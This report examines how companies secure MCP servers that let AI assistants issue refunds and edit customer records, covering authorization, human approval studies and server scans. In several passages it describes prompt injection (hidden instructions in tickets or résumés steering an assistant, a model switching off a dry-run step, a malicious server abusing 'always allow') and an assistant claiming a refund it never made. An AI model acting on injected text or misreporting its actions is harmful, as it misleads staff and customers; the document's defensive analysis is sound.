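2. The client presents this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the admin server. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and roles against the company's policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns an identity assertion. This is a short-lived signed statement that, in the words of Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, "*this user*, through *this client*, may reach *this MCP server*".
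4. The client takes the assertion to the admin server's authorization server, which checks the signature, the issuer, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It then returns an ordinary access token.

The identity provider can also give employees different access to the same server. According to WorkOS, the assertion lists scopes, so the policy could give first-line staff the refund scope and only team leads the suspension scope. This would prevent the trainee from giving herself refund access by consenting to it. The company still has to decide what each scope permits and enforce those limits. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, describes checking the assertion and then issuing its own scoped tokens for its MCP server.

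The main benefit is central control over access. A new support employee can use the admin server from the first sign-in. Someone who moves to marketing loses access when a manager changes their group, an example of what the Agentic AI Foundation describes as managing access through the employee lifecycle. The Model Context Protocol announcement adds that the company gets one audit trail for access decisions, and that staff are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. That audit trail shows who could reach the server but not which refunds they issued, so the server still needs its own log.

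Removing a departing employee at the identity provider immediately prevents new tokens from being issued, but an existing token may keep working until it expires because the identity provider plays no part in individual tool calls. The extension's documentation states that removal takes effect immediately, which is true only of new tokens. If tokens last eight hours, an employee dismissed at ten in the morning could issue refunds until the evening. The company needs either short token lifetimes or a way to notify the server that an account has closed.

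The drawback is that employees no longer see a consent page for each server, showing what the assistant is about to gain. The announcement presents this as an advantage, and most employees probably clicked through those pages anyway. But with the extension, an administrator who adds the whole customer department to the refund group gives everyone's assistant the power to issue refunds. No employee has to agree, and nobody outside the IT team is likely to notice. Groups that began as mailing lists or for sharing folders are a particular risk, because whoever maintains them may not know that they now control access to money.

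The extension is also new. Extensions are off by default, and according to the charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group, this one helps only if the identity provider, the assistant and the MCP server's authorization server all support it. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic's Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as server operators. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. The format of the identity assertion was still a draft internet standard in May 2026, so details could change. A company that writes its own admin server may have to build the authorization server's side of the exchange or buy a product that includes it.

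### Checks that the server has to supply

Even with every authorization rule in place, the company has to answer several questions about each refund. The table uses a refund of 30 euros to Ms Novak as an example.

| Question | What the specification provides | What the company has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token valid and meant for this server? | A required check | Code that performs the check |
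| May the assistant issue refunds? | Scopes and the 403 reply | A refund scope, and a rule that the tool needs it |
| May this employee issue refunds? | Nothing in the core rules, but the enterprise extension can apply the company's policy | Correct groups and a role check |
| Are the customer, payment and amount right? | Nothing | Checks in the refund tool |
| Did a person approve the refund? | A recommendation to developers | An assistant or server that asks |

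The first row applies only if the server uses authorization. The NSA reports, without giving a count, that many implementations omit authentication and that those with it often do not distinguish between roles. In May 2026, a month before the enterprise extension became stable, the agency also criticised the protocol for having no way to exchange role permissions when a client connects. The extension partly addresses this because the identity provider now applies roles before it issues an assertion, but the core protocol still doesn't require anyone to use roles.

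Like a role, the refund scope applies to every customer. The specification allows a server to look at the contents of a call before deciding which scopes to require, so the company could, for example, require an additional scope for refunds above 20 euros. A scope for each customer would be impractical, because it would mean thousands of scopes and a new consent page for almost every ticket. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake. The refund tool still has to check the customer and the payment, for example against a capability for that one refund.

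Tokens can also become broader than anyone intended. If the server's 401 reply names no scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. *Security Best Practices* justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose assistant can't interpret a particular server's scopes, so the authorization server and the user should choose among them. It also warns that users abandon consent pages with long lists and that a stolen broad token does more damage. The specification tries to resolve this conflict by treating the published list as the minimum for basic use. But if the subscription company published all its scopes and left them out of the 401 reply, the assistant would request the scope for suspensions every morning, even if it only needed to read a ticket.

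Scopes accumulate during the day as well. At each step-up, the client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An employee who reads tickets in the morning, issues a refund at noon and changes an email address at three ends up with a token that covers all three. The MCP server may also request scopes in advance if the client is likely to need them soon. To limit this accumulation, the company can have its MCP server publish only the reading scopes and request the others one at a time. Its authorization server may also issue fewer scopes than the client requested. For example, the authorization server could drop the refund scope after an hour, but the employee would then have to go through another consent page to issue a refund.

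Another gap is that nobody verifies the labels a server can give its tools. These labels, called annotations, indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it reaches outside systems. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) examines what they can realistically do. The specification calls them hints because they come unverified from the server itself, so a tool labelled read-only could delete an account. The subscription company can rely on the labels on its own six tools as far as it trusts its programmers, and an assistant could use them to decide when to ask for approval. Labels on an outside server's tools deserve less trust. The NSA adds that after users have approved a server, it can often change what its tools do without triggering a new approval.

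Even accurate labels would describe each tool in isolation, so the danger of combining servers would remain, as the maintainers note in the same post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Enterprise-Managed Authorization can increase that danger because it automatically connects every server an administrator has enabled for the employee, whether or not the employee needs it. The authorization rules do not address which servers may be connected together, so the administrator should decide.

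Logging, like the approval of individual calls, is largely up to the developer. According to the NSA, the specification gives only basic guidance, and many servers record little or nothing. The agency recommends recording every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. For the subscription company, each entry would include the employee, the assistant, the customer, the amount and the result. A log with only the service credential's name would show that the server issued 200 refunds, but not who requested them.

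New protocol features require new checks. SecurityWeek reports that researchers are concerned about long-running tasks, which let a client start resource-intensive work with one small request and then disconnect. An attacker could overload a server by starting many of them. The researchers say the added risk comes from servers adopting such features, and they do not consider the protocol itself more vulnerable. None of the company's six tools needs more than a few seconds, so the company can leave long-running tasks out.

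### Official guidance in 2026

Public bodies and OWASP mostly recommend stricter versions of what the specification advises. In February, OWASP published a guide to building secure MCP servers. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, it calls for OAuth, a complete ban on forwarding tokens, and cryptographic signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a tool's description. OWASP's list of the ten main MCP risks is a working draft, according to Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10*. In May, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It describes a hypothetical case similar to the subscription company's. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds an outside scheduling component with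 broad access. An attacker takes over the component, and because the agent relies on earlier authorization decisions, it makes account changes that should have required a new check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions for each action, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and preventing agents from altering the logs. They also advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Read strictly, that advice would rule out most of the six tools, since even "find customer" returns personal information.

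## How companies build these tools and whether staff catch mistakes

Some companies already let support and operations staff change customer records through an assistant, which goes further than the agencies advise. Most published accounts come from the consultancies, agencies and software vendors that build or sell these projects. They are good evidence of which designs companies use but weaker evidence of how well those designs work. Most designs rely at some point on an employee to read a proposed change and notice if it is wrong. Researchers have tested that ability mainly on programmers and volunteers, and both groups approved many requests they should have refused.

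### Who can use which tools

Swifteq's *MCP toolsets for customer support teams* advertises a product that gives each support tier its own list of tools. For example, first-tier staff can look up an order, but only second-tier staff can issue a refund. A sample screen shows 12 tools for the first tier, 19 for the second and 26 for the escalation team. Swifteq says short lists also help the model, because most models start to choose badly once they have more than 30 to 50 tools. It cites no test for that range, but Levelbrook, whose first server had more than 40 tools, found a trimmed list of 22 much more usable. Levelbrook also checks the employee's role on every call, because a client can still call a hidden tool by name.

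A company can also limit the tools available to everyone, whatever their role. Auralis' *What MCP is* describes a helpdesk product whose server offers one fixed set of tools and no other route into the product. Each tool has a minimum role, so a "viewer" can read a ticket, but replying to the customer requires at least the "editor" role. If someone gives a trainee the administrator role by mistake, the trainee's assistant still can't do anything outside the fixed set. That set is fairly large, though, and includes merging tickets and inviting new teammates. Auralis also admits that its documentation listed an outdated number of tools for months. It now refers administrators to a list generated from the running server, which is the list a company should review.

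Companies also differ in how much they let each tool do. Levelbrook names its tools after specific jobs, such as correcting the signatory on a contract. It avoids a general "update record" tool because the model would use it confidently and incorrectly. Okta, which sells identity software, has an early-access server for administrators with a broader "manage user" tool that can create, update, deactivate and delete users. The token's scopes and the employee's own permissions therefore determine whether the employee's assistant can delete a user, which is hard to tell from the list of tools.

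Zapier, which connects business applications, lets each employee have a separate server. An IT administrator with access to that server can remove tools that should not be there, but only if someone checks it. A central list of allowed tools is safer when a company wants to restrict staff to a fixed set.

### Using the checks a company already has

Most business applications have an API, a set of requests that other software can send them. GrowXLabs' *Role-Aware Claude MCP + Company Second Brain* describes an operations team whose assistant makes every change through the API that the company's admin panel already uses. When an employee asks the assistant to approve an expense, the server sends the same request as the panel's "approve" button, with that employee's token. The application then validates the request, checks the employee's role and logs the action as usual. Auralis does much the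 same, so when a developer tightens a rule, the change applies to both the assistant and the ordinary interface.

Using the admin panel's existing API avoids a common source of mistakes, since nobody has to copy each check into a second program. But some panels enforce a rule only on the page, for example by greying out a button, and a direct request to the API would bypass it. The company should test the API without the panel before relying on it. The API will also accept a valid change to the wrong customer's record.

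GrowXLabs lets the model write its own database query, but the server accepts only a single command that reads data, and the database returns only the rows that the employee could see in the application. This is much more flexible than a fixed "find customer" tool, but a support employee who is allowed to open any customer's record could copy all of them with one query instead of thousands of calls.

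### Previews, caps and logs

Levelbrook requires a dry run, which shows what a change would do without making it. The model first calls the tool with the dry-run setting on, which is the default. The server returns a diff, a list of the old and new values. Once the employee confirms, the model repeats the call with the setting off. The first version of the server had no dry runs, and within two days an employee approved a wrong correction that the model had presented confidently. Levelbrook then made dry runs mandatory for every tool that changes data.

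In one case, an employee asked the assistant to fix the line items on a contract because the totals looked wrong. The proposed corrections would have taken $48,000 off the customer's account. The employee hesitated and asked an engineer, who found that the records were right and the customer had misread an invoice. The whole exchange took 90 seconds. The preview clearly helped, but $48,000 would worry most people, and a $48 error might well have gone through.

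In Levelbrook's published code sketch, the model fills in the dry-run setting, so a model that follows an instruction hidden in a ticket could turn the setting off in its first call. The assistant application may still ask for confirmation, but the server shouldn't depend on that. It would be safer for the server to store the proposed change and make exactly that change only after the employee presses a button that the model can't press. Plural has a roughly similar optional step. According to Smallberg, its system can show exactly what will run and wait for the employee to confirm.

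Levelbrook regrets not limiting how many times a day each employee could use the destructive tools. Nobody had abused them, but the company wanted to rule out accidents. Small refunds can add up to a large sum, so a company would do well to set daily limits before launch.

Logs are more common. Levelbrook records every call, including reads, dry runs and errors, with the employee's identity, the context of the request and the diff. Its log accepts new entries but no edits. Swifteq also compares what the assistant claimed to have done with the calls that actually ran. If the assistant tells a customer that a refund is on the way but no refund call ran, the log flags the claim. Without this check, the company might only find out when the customer complains.

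A name in the log shows whose assistant sent a call, but not whether that person read the preview or whether text in a stranger's ticket prompted the call. A company that treats the name as proof of fault could blame an employee for a prompt injection. Recording what the preview contained and how long it was on the screen would help.

### What deployers say they gain

The main benefit they report is that staff need engineers less often. Levelbrook says first-line requests to engineers for edits fell by about 70%, and the median time to resolve the affected kinds of ticket fell from about 25 minutes to 6. Smallberg also counts the saving on admin panels as a benefit. He says Plural's tools go through the same tests and reviews as its product because they share a codebase.

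Deployers also claim that staff get narrower access, which is true compared with the alternatives they choose. GrowXLabs compares its server with a standard connector for Supabase, a database service, and says that connector gives every caller one key to read and write every table. Swifteq compares its product with a shared administrator token pasted into everybody's settings. Almost any role check would improve on these, but the gain over a well-built admin panel is smaller. Auralis requires the same minimum role for a tool as for the equivalent request in its ordinary API. The assistant can therefore do no more than the employee, and somewhat less, because it can't reach the rest of the product.

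Smallberg thinks Plural's logs are often better than those of custom admin tools, which may not record who did something or what resulted. A company could add the same log to its panel, but many companies never go back to improve an old panel, and building a new server is a good opportunity to get the log right.

### How often people approve

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. Some offered automatic reviewers as an alternative, but these gave users little insight or control.

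The best figures on how people respond to permission prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. Users accepted 93% of its prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates are weak evidence of inattention by themselves, because if one request in a hundred were bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Measuring attention requires inserting a bad request and seeing who refuses it.

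In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers did a coding exercise, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the prompt on the screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than real users. The stakes were equally low throughout each session, though, so low stakes alone don't explain the decline. Repetition probably does, although paid testers may also get bored sooner than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

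*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. According to the paper, this is more consistent with habit than with reviewers learning that the agents were reliable, though some of the reduction may have been rational.

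Programmers are partly aware of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. It found that 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people don't always notice their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found such unnoticed lapses in preliminary research with 12 people on everyday AI use, before its main study of 36 people programming with an agent.

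The number and wording of approval prompts both contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work on files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Prompts in a support tool can be clearer, since "refund 30 euros to Ms Novak" is much easier to understand than a line of code.

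Asking for approval less often may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but users evidently don't approve everything automatically. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at checkpoints during a task with confirmation at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the checkpoints. In Salerno and colleagues' own survey, 76.6% of respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Both results support letting lookups run freely and asking only about changes.

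### People who are not engineers

The nearest evidence on other staff is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

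In one group of 34 people, every action needed the participant's approval, and participants approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions. Some of these were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 people allowed. Without that action, the rate falls to 32%. But 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, though they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and the unwanted actions were of a different kind.

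A second group of 35 participants began by setting rules for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This group saw fewer prompts than the first, so showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee closer attention. Participants in every group reported feeling in control. Yan cautions that the study doesn't establish why the second group approved more. Still, a company that wants firm limits should probably set them itself instead of asking each employee to choose.

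People find it even harder to notice that someone has manipulated the assistant. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks with a compromised assistant. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé influenced the assistant's choice of candidate. Across the nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the assistant's process and paid less attention to the content. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to check. A hidden instruction in a support ticket poses much the same problem, though an employee who reads the ticket has a better chance of seeing the instruction.

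These results are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Other research suggests it is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

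That is encouraging for support teams, who know their customers and have to deal with the complaints if a change is wrong. But code reviewers are experts too, and their scrutiny still declined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when the correction took extra work. Support staff face a similar situation, because they can approve a change with one click but may have to do the job by hand if they refuse it.

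None of these studies measured support staff approving refunds or account changes in their own systems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied real customer-service staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, but it looked at their chats with customers. Staff who used the AI tool responded faster and sent a larger share of the messages. It is unclear whether that pace leaves enough time to check a proposed refund.

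### Prose summaries and before-and-after views

Suppose the assistant proposes changing Ms Novak's email address. It might write, "I've prepared the update to Ms Novak's contact details that she requested," which sounds routine. The server could instead show the employee a table.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Address on file since 2021 | Address from today's ticket |
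| Where password resets go | Address on file since 2021 | Address from today's ticket |
| Where invoices go | Address on file since 2021 | Address from today's ticket |

An ordinary diff would contain only the first row, because only one field in the record changes. A programmer has to add the second row, which might make an employee think of an account takeover. Even with both rows, the employee can't tell from the table whether Ms Novak really wrote the ticket.

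*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such details help. In one scenario, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant later asks to send the auditor a file that has a harmless name but contains the full invoice data. The study divided 80 volunteers among four displays, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

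| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

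Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The gain from arranging the facts better could be due to chance, because there were only 20 people per display. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

More detail also slows staff down and leads them to reject more good proposals. Suppose staff review 1,000 proposals, of which ten are wrong, and the rates in the table apply. With the short description, they would approve five or six of the wrong ones and reject about 80 good ones. With the best display, they would approve two or three wrong ones and reject about 140 good ones. At the median times, the review would take about nine hours instead of four and a half. The rates would probably differ in a real support team, where bad requests are rare, but the calculation suggests keeping the detailed view for changes that could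 do serious harm.

Structured reports also convey things that prose leaves out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) scored how much of a coding task's state could be recovered from an agent's reports, counting only facts that could not be inferred otherwise. Adding a prose summary raised the score from 0.017 to 0.031, and adding a structured report raised it to 0.281. The structured versions were about twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

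People can miss an agent's mistakes even when its work is clearly laid out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but only two were in the basket. In the last, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

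For this reason, the server should generate the before-and-after view from the record. A table written by the model can contain the same mistakes as the model's prose. Levelbrook's server produces the tables, and employees always see them next to the model's summary. None of these studies directly compared such a view of a customer record with a prose summary, so the evidence for it comes from similar tasks.

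### Success stories without a comparison group

Levelbrook reports no data-integrity incidents traced to the assistant in the first six months, but it also describes the wrong correction that an employee approved within two days of launch. Levelbrook does not explain how both statements can be true. Someone may have reversed the correction before it did any harm, or the six months may have begun later. Levelbrook counts only incidents "traced to the assistant", so its figure may also exclude errors that nobody noticed and errors that the company attributed to the employee who clicked "approve".

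Failures are probably under-reported. A consultancy has little reason to publish a project that went badly, and its client may not allow it to. A small mistaken refund may never be noticed, because the customer who receives it is unlikely to complain.

The reported fall from 25 minutes to 6 is relative to an engineer sharing a console over a video call. Nobody measured the alternative of adding forms to the existing admin panel, which might have saved much of the same time. For a fair test, a company could give half its support team the assistant and the other half an improved panel with the same actions and limits. It would then count errors in a random sample of changed records from both groups, rather than rely on complaints.

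A company can measure the approval step more cheaply by planting known errors in an agent's output and tracking whether the reviewer catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The subscription company could occasionally show an employee a proposed refund for the wrong customer, and block the refund even if the employee approves it. One such test per employee per month would produce 480 results a year, enough to tell whether staff catch most wrong refunds or very few. The paper also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, which is relevant to support teams judged on tickets closed per hour.

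## What scans of thousands of servers found

The previous section relied on what companies chose to publish about their servers. Researchers have also examined thousands of servers directly, by reading their source code or contacting them over the internet. Many of these servers don't check who is calling. But most are public, and many are demonstrations or one person's project, so a company can't assume the percentages apply to its internal server.

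### One sign-in shared by every caller

The most relevant study for a limited admin server is *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026). It covers 6,137 server projects from two public collections, about 85% of which had 50 or fewer stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study examines whether a server can identify who made the call it is carrying out, and it describes three patterns. The table applies them to the subscription company, where a team lead and a first-line employee share the six-tool server and only the team lead may suspend accounts.

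| Pattern | When the server checks | What happens when the first-line employee calls "suspend account" |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Never | The server suspends the account |
| One check reused for every caller | Once, when the team lead signs in | The server suspends the account |
| A check tied to the caller | On every call | The server refuses |

In the second pattern, the team lead signs in at nine, and the server confirms that she may use all six tools and keeps that approval in memory. At ten, the first-line employee's assistant requests a suspension. The server finds the stored approval and carries out the suspension, although nobody has stolen a password or token. If the log takes its names from the stored sign-in, it will list the suspension under the team lead. The approval would also work for a stranger who could reach the server's address, and it might keep working after the team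 lead left the company, until somebody restarted the server.

This fault is easy to miss because it depends on who signs in first. If the first-line employee had signed in first that day, the server would have stored his narrower permissions and refused the suspension. A tester who restarts the server, signs in as a first-line employee and attempts a suspension would also be refused, and would conclude that the check works. To catch the fault, the company has to repeat the test after a team lead has used the server.

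To examine so many projects, the researchers wrote a program that finds the code each tool call triggers. It then follows every route from that code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting another service, and looks for an authorization check on the way. When the code contained a check but it was unclear whether the check applied to each call, the researchers started the server on their own computer and made the call. They counted a failure if the call succeeded under an authorization left over from earlier. They did not test any server that a company was running.

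The researchers classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Of these, 1,279 had no check, 242 checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 checked while running but relied on what was in memory or checked only some calls. These groups overlap, so they add up to more than 2,846. The paper lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 unaccounted for. If the program couldn't classify the rest, nearly 53% of the servers it could classify were insecure. In a sample of 100 projects that the researchers checked by hand, the program missed 8% to 10% of the authorization cases.

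A server's popularity did not indicate that it was secure. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars, 23 (35%) were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. There are too few popular servers to conclude that they are less secure.

The study's definition of "insecure" is broad. A server on a developer's laptop could fail the study's test without putting anyone at risk if it has only one caller and no other person or program can reach it. The study also checked 87 popular open-source projects for authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely, and found them in eight, or 9%, which is far below 46.4%.

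The broad definition is right for the subscription company, though, because 40 people share its server. One of the study's examples, a server for the workplace chat service Slack, has the same structure. It signs in once, at start-up, with a powerful token and then reads or posts messages for anyone who can call it.

The researchers recommend creating a separate session for each caller during the opening handshake. The July revision of the protocol removed that handshake, so servers that follow the revision have to identify the caller from the token in each request. This makes the second pattern less natural to write, but a programmer can still store an approval and reuse it. All the code in the study predates the revision, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since.

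### Servers that anyone on the internet can call

A missing login is easier to detect from outside. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the protocol on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

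Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without a login, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key, which works like a password for software. A fixed key keeps strangers out, but if 40 support staff share one, it doesn't show whether a request came from a trainee or a team lead.

Zhou and colleagues also examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One held a company's customer database. The company had meant the server to be internal, but it was in effect a "find customer" tool with no login, and anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers, and email and physical addresses. The paper doesn't give the size of the selection, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

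The team then tested the sign-in process of 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. At 114 of them, anyone could anonymously register a new client with any return address, which is the first step in the attack on remembered consent. At 81 of the 119, the authorization server did not require the secret that protects one-time codes, or accepted a weaker version of it.

However, "every one" refers to an unusual group of servers. The team considered only the 1,118 that let clients register themselves, because arranging access to the others by hand would have taken too long. It then dropped 316 of those because strict company access controls kept the testers out. A server that accepts only one preregistered assistant would not have been tested.

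For *Exposed by Design*, the independent security researcher Padilla (2026) found 640 live servers in July 2026, tested 414 of them, and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Much of the gap between this and the less alarming Fudan figure comes from what each study counted.

| Source | Servers counted | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No login of any kind | 40.55% |
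| Zhou and colleagues | The same 7,973 | No OAuth, even if the server requires a key | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 464 live servers in one of four searches | Tools that run without any credential | 22.8% |
| Padilla | 414 servers that could be tested | No OAuth, even if the server requires a key | 91.8% |

Padilla's tests left out servers that rejected the opening message because it came without a login, so the last row mostly describes servers that were already open. The first and third rows are more useful to a company that wants to know what share of public servers are open to anyone. Their figures still differ by a factor of nearly two, probably because the two studies searched in different places.

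Padilla's other results suggest that many public servers are experiments. Of the 464 servers in that search, 193 had disappeared three days later, whereas a company would keep its refund server running. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run commands on the host computer without a login, which is the kind of access a limited admin server is meant to prevent.

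### Where listed servers are hosted

OX Security, a security vendor, studied public directories of servers that people can install or connect to. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a member of its research team describes collecting 15,465 listings, which contained 5,095 different hostnames. The published results cover where those hosts are and whether they still exist, but not whether they require a login.

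OX found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States. This is a problem only for a company that has to keep its data in the United States, and the subscription company, which bills in euros, might prefer a European host. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used services that typically connect a program on a personal computer to the internet so that others can reach it. The title of OX's full report, *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, is more alarming than these percentages.

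About 2.3% of the servers' hostnames no longer worked, and six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. The buyer would receive calls from every assistant that still had the old address in its settings. A company that lets staff use outside servers should therefore review its list of approved servers regularly. Its own admin server is safe from this as long as the company renews the domain.

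OX also tested what happens after a user clicks "always allow". *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a malicious server that asked Anthropic's coding assistant for a harmless file. After the user chose "always allow", the server obtained a file of the kind that often holds passwords, with no further prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, but the permission setting matters more here than the model. If a support employee chose "always allow" for the refund tool, a later refund prompted by a customer's ticket would also go through without the employee's approval.

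### Tools that fetch any address they receive

Some flaws turn up even in servers from large, well-staffed organisations. One is server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server contact an address the attacker chooses. The server is inside the company's network, so it may be able to reach systems that the attacker can't. This makes it another confused deputy, because the attacker is using the server's network access.

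None of the subscription company's six tools accepts a web address. If the company added a seventh that opened links in tickets, so that the assistant could read customers' screenshots, a customer could send a link to an internal page and the tool would fetch it. On many cloud services, a machine can get its own login credentials from an internal address.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had corrected this mistake: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had found all five flaws. He said that five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

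Google's flaw was in a toolbox that connects assistants to databases. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's list of known software flaws, the toolbox did some checking of its input but then followed redirects, which are replies that send a request on to another address, without checking where they led. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Its fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses. An address rule, like a permission check, protects only the tool that applies it. On a JPMorgan server, one tool fetched pages only from approved sites, while another fetched any address it received.

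In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no code in common would keep making this mistake, and the five cases support his prediction. JPMorgan's server began as a copy of an Amazon project, but the original never fetched addresses that callers supplied, so the bank's version introduced the flaw. However, five cases found by someone who was looking for them can't establish how common the mistake is.

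Estimates of how common request forgery is differ. Padilla found signs of it on 29 of 414 servers, or 7%. CloudTweaks (2026) reports that the firm BlueRock Security found one form of it in 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers, and cautions that this is not an industry-wide rate. Padilla's evidence is partly indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond when told to fetch the address that supplies cloud credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds otherwise. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but the attempt may have failed and timed out.

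### How far the numbers apply inside a company

The servers that matter most to support teams are largely missing from these scans. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) draws on responses from 46 software engineers about how they build and use MCP servers at work. It also quotes Jeremiah Lowin, who created a popular kit for building them. He estimates that perhaps ten public servers are heavily used and that the many others have almost no users. He says nearly every team his company talks to builds servers for colleagues, including people who are not engineers. Lowin has an interest in saying that companies use MCP, but he also sees more internal projects than an outside scanner can.

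One of the article's examples resembles the subscription company. GetYourGuide, which sells tours and activities, built a server that lets customer-care staff ask how many people were on a booking or whether it had been refunded before. In December 2025 the company was introducing it more widely and planned to add "bigger, bolder workflows". A scan of the public internet would not show whether that server checks each employee's role.

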